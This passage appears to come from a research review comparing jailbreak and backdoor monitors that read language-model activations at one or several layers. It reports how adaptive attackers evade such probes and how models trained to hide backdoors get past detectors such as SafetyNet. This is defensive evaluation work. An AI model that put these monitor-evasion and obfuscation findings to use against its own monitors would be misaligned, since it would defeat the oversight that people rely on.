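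A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. An attacker may find it fairly easy to make any one score look harmless but hard to give all 15 normal values at once. Depth could contribute to that difficulty, since the attacker controls layer 32 only indirectly, but reading several token positions at a single layer could also contribute.

### How much the extra layers contributed

The two monitors use different layers and token positions, measure different directions, and combine scores by different rules. To isolate the effect of the layers, Derya and Sunar varied only the new monitor's layers. They tested each version on the 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield.

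| Layers read | Attacks caught, out of 164 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 160 | 0.992 |
| 25 | 113 | 0.946 |
| 32 | 156 | 0.987 |
| 18 and 32 | 163 | 0.996 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | 164 | 0.995 |
| 18, 22, 25, 29 and 32 | 164 | 0.996 |

Layer 18 alone caught 160 of the prompts, while JBShield caught almost none of them. Adding the other two layers caught only four more, so nearly all of the improvement on these attacks came from the other changes. Adding token positions helped more than adding layers. A version that read all three layers but only the last token caught 152 prompts, 12 fewer than the version that read five positions.

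These numbers could understate the value of depth, because the attacks were static. A single-layer monitor might catch 160 prompts that weren't designed to evade it and still fail against someone who targets it. A direct test would attack the version that reads only layer 18, with the same knowledge and effort, but Derya and Sunar do not report one. If that attack also succeeded on about 7 of 100 requests, the extra layers would have added nothing, but if it succeeded on 50, they would explain most of the new monitor's strength. A fair test would also give the single-layer monitor 15 scores, for example by reading 15 token positions, because matching five scores may be easier than matching 15, wherever they come from.

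### Ordinary jailbreaks that the new monitor misses

The new monitor also did worse than JBShield on some well-known jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar tested both on 50 prompts from each of nine methods. The new monitor matched or beat JBShield on six of them, and caught every prompt from five. The other three methods gave these results:

| Jailbreak method | JBShield caught | New monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
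| GCG (adds a string of tokens found by automated search) | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable prompts) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 77% | 58% |

JBShield had an advantage in this test because it was given 30 examples of each type of jailbreak, and the test assumed that the developer knew which type to expect. The new monitor was given no examples of jailbreaks, which is closer to a developer's position when a new jailbreak appears.

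Even so, the PAIR result is a reason for caution about the 7% figure. PAIR needs no access to the model's internals and is not designed to evade the monitor, yet the monitor failed to flag 42% of its prompts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 42% includes prompts that may not have led to a harmful answer. But black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones is a warning sign of gradient masking.

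A simpler explanation is that PAIR can reword the whole request, while the adaptive attacks could only add a string of tokens to it. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's natural phrasing produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. Nobody has reported a version of PAIR that adapts to the new monitor, and such a version might succeed far more often than 7% of the time. All of the results come from one model, and a model with a different depth would need a different choice of layers.

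### Single-layer monitors under attack

Attacks on single-layer monitors offer an indirect comparison. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tests a probe at layer 24 of the small model Qwen3-4B. The probe detects prompt injection, which is the use of instructions hidden in material the model reads. An attacker with full access reduced the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5% at a 5% false positive rate, and the model still followed the hidden instructions.

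*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* describes this as the expected result for any single-layer monitor, but does not test an attack on a monitor that uses more than one layer. The same attack barely affected a separate text classifier, whose recall fell from 62.5% to 60%. The attacker had not targeted the classifier, so this shows only that the evasion did not transfer automatically. The result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a probe and a text classifier tend to miss different attacks.

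This probe's 52.5% miss rate is not directly comparable with the 7% success rate against the three-layer monitor, because the two tests used different models, kinds of harm and attacks, and the monitors combine their readings differently.

In Google's tests, a single-layer monitor's miss rate varied widely even though the layer stayed the same. The Gemini probe missed 42.5% of the requests rewritten as stories but 8.6% of plainly worded ones. When Kramár and colleagues changed how the same trained probe pooled its readings across tokens, it missed 23.0% of the stories, but its false alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks rose from 6.7% to 12.8%. A similar difference in miss rates between two papers could therefore come from token pooling alone.

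The stories were also a fairly weak adaptive attack. Kramár and colleagues first gave the attacking model several tries at each request, with feedback on which earlier attempts had worked. Starting fresh each time worked at least as well, so their final test used a single rewrite. The attacking model had no access to the probe's internal workings, and an attacker with that access might have evaded the probe more often.

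Adding a second layer helps little if its probe detects the wrong thing. When attacks got past Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe on Vicuna-7B, their probe at an earlier layer was no real backup because it mostly detected topic. It distinguished two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.87, but harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about monitors with good probes at several depths.

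*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) tested another single-layer monitor, but its results are no longer usable. The monitor is a response-time probe, which reads the activations at the first few tokens of the model's answer and stops the answer if they look harmful. The tests included attackers who knew about the probe. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code meant the experimental results were not supported.

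Mitra argues on theoretical grounds that a detector that compares one layer's activations with a harmless reference cannot catch an attack that makes them match the reference. This is true, but it is equally true of 30 layers if an attacker can make all of them match, so the argument alone gives no reason to expect more layers to help.

### Other monitors that read several layers

HiddenDetect also measures how closely activations match a refusal direction at several layers, but it reads only the last token and combines the similarities into one score. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. On Llama-2, 78% of the attacks evaded HiddenDetect and got a harmful answer. On Vicuna, 90% did, and HiddenDetect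 caught almost none of the attacks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacks moved the signs of harm into layers that HiddenDetect does not read. They may be right, but the result also shows that an attacker can evade a monitor that reads several layers. HiddenDetect and Representation Trajectory Verification both check several layers for refusal, yet HiddenDetect failed almost completely while Representation Trajectory Verification caught most attacks. The comparison is loose because the tests used different models and attacks, but it suggests that the rule for combining scores can matter more than whether a monitor reads several layers.

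The same researchers propose a detector that checks, at each layer, where a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours rank in a fixed bank of reference prompts. It flags prompts whose ranks change unusually with depth. Training requires only harmless examples. The detector still caught 85% of attacks on Vicuna when the attacker knew about it.

This is the best result for a many-layer monitor apart from Derya and Sunar's, but it needs the same caution as the early nearest-neighbour defences for images. Ranks change in jumps, which makes gradient search difficult. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, but Sitawarin and Wagner got around a similar obstacle when they defeated deep k-nearest neighbours. The 85% figure would be more convincing if an outside group had tried a similar attack on this monitor.

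The two research groups also disagree about how the representations of jailbreaks change through the network. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers, but Derya and Sunar found that their attacks on JBShield moved back towards harmful ones. Both detectors rely on attacks looking different at different depths. If the pattern varies with the attack and the model, a detector that works on one set of attacks may miss others.

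Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attackers with full access could evade probes even when the monitor averaged their scores over many layers. Derya and Sunar note that these attackers have more access than someone who can only type text, and say it is an open question whether their own monitor would withstand them.

### Models trained to hide from the monitor

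SafetyNet combines several detectors at a single layer, so it tests whether using different kinds of detectors helps, but not whether combining layers does. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, designed it to catch backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only after a trigger, such as a particular word. Its main version uses attention patterns instead of activations. These patterns record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Four detectors each learn normal patterns in a different way, and SafetyNet flags an input if any of them classifies it as abnormal.

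SafetyNet averaged 98.9% accuracy across five models on one set of backdoors. When Chaudhary and Barez trained the models to hide the backdoor, the average fell to 89.8%. Most of the decline came from Llama-3, where accuracy fell from 100% to 69.1%.

Training a model to hide from one detector could make it easier for another to catch. On Llama-3, a detector that looks for simple linear structure caught 33.6% of harmful cases before the model learned to hide and 100% afterwards. Chaudhary and Barez conclude that information hidden from one detector tends to become visible to another. If something similar happened between layers, that would support reading many of them. But each training run targeted one detector or one general property of the attention patterns. None targeted all four detectors together, as an attacker who knew about SafetyNet would try to do.

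SafetyNet also has a problem with false alarms. On a second set of backdoors, Chaudhary and Barez set each detector's threshold only half a standard deviation above the average score for normal inputs. If those scores follow a bell curve, each detector would flag about 31% of normal inputs, and the combined monitor would flag at least as many. The paper also reports conflicting results, with a perfect AUROC for the combined monitor in the main results but values between 0.66 and 0.78 in a second comparison on two of the same models.

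Gupta and Jenner (2026), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that adding more probes barely helped against a model trained to evade them.
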